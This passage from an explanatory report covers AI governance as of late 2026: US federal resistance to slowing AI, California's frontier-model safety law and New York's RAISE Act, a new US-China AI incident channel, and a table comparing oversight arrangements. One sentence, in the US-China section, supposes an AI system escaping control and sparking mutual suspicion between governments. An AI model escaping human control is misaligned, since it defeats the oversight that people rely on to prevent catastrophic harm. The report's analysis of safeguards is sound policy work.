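President Trump rejected slowing down AI in September 2026, saying that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he would never stifle the technology. His administration has long treated AI as a race with China, and a pause would achieve little if it simply gave China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected more mildly. He implied that the industry didn't need to coordinate a slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

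His example shows that a company can stop by itself when it sees a problem, but not that every company will. A single company that doesn't stop may be enough to cause harm. The race with China is a better argument against acting alone than against an agreement that includes China.

States have filled some of the gap. The bill that Newsom vetoed was meant to protect against "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", as Druzin and colleagues quote it. A year later he signed a lighter law, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.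 They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Two features of the Californian law partly fix weaknesses described earlier. Companies must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers these risks before a product goes on sale. They must also follow their own published plan. They can still weaken it, but they must publish the new version and explain the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spends in two days searching its records for incidents.

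New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies had to start registering in November. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. According to voter surveys that Uuk cites, worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress in November. The new Congress meets in January, though Trump can still veto its bills.

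The United States and China took a first step together in September 2026, when the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system escaped and each government suspected the other of an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But neither the United States nor China has agreed to give up any AI capability, and either government could still choose not to warn the other.

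The table compares the main arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it searches for | Who can act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banned practices | Ten practices, including social scoring and nudification | Candidates for new bans, once a year | Parliament and the Council add bans; national authorities and the AI Office enforce them | Under a year from the Grok investigation to the newest bans |
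| EU rules on general-purpose models | Nothing in advance, but the Commission can withdraw a model | Four named risks and any others a company finds | The Commission | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days; still at the questioning stage after nearly four months |
| OpenAI's framework | Advanced hacking help from the general version of Astra | Dangerous abilities in a few chosen fields | OpenAI | 25 days from the first warning about Astra to its classification |
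| Anthropic's policy | Nothing automatically | Risks that the company assesses in its own reports | Anthropic | Whenever it decides to act |
| California and New York laws | Nothing directly | Catastrophic risks and safety incidents | State officials | Incident reports in 1 to 15 days |
| US-China dialogue | Nothing | Incidents that either side chooses to raise | Both governments | Depends on both governments |
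| Proposed red lines | Uses and abilities that governments agree to forbid | Breaches of the agreed lines | Governments that join | Campaigners wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 |
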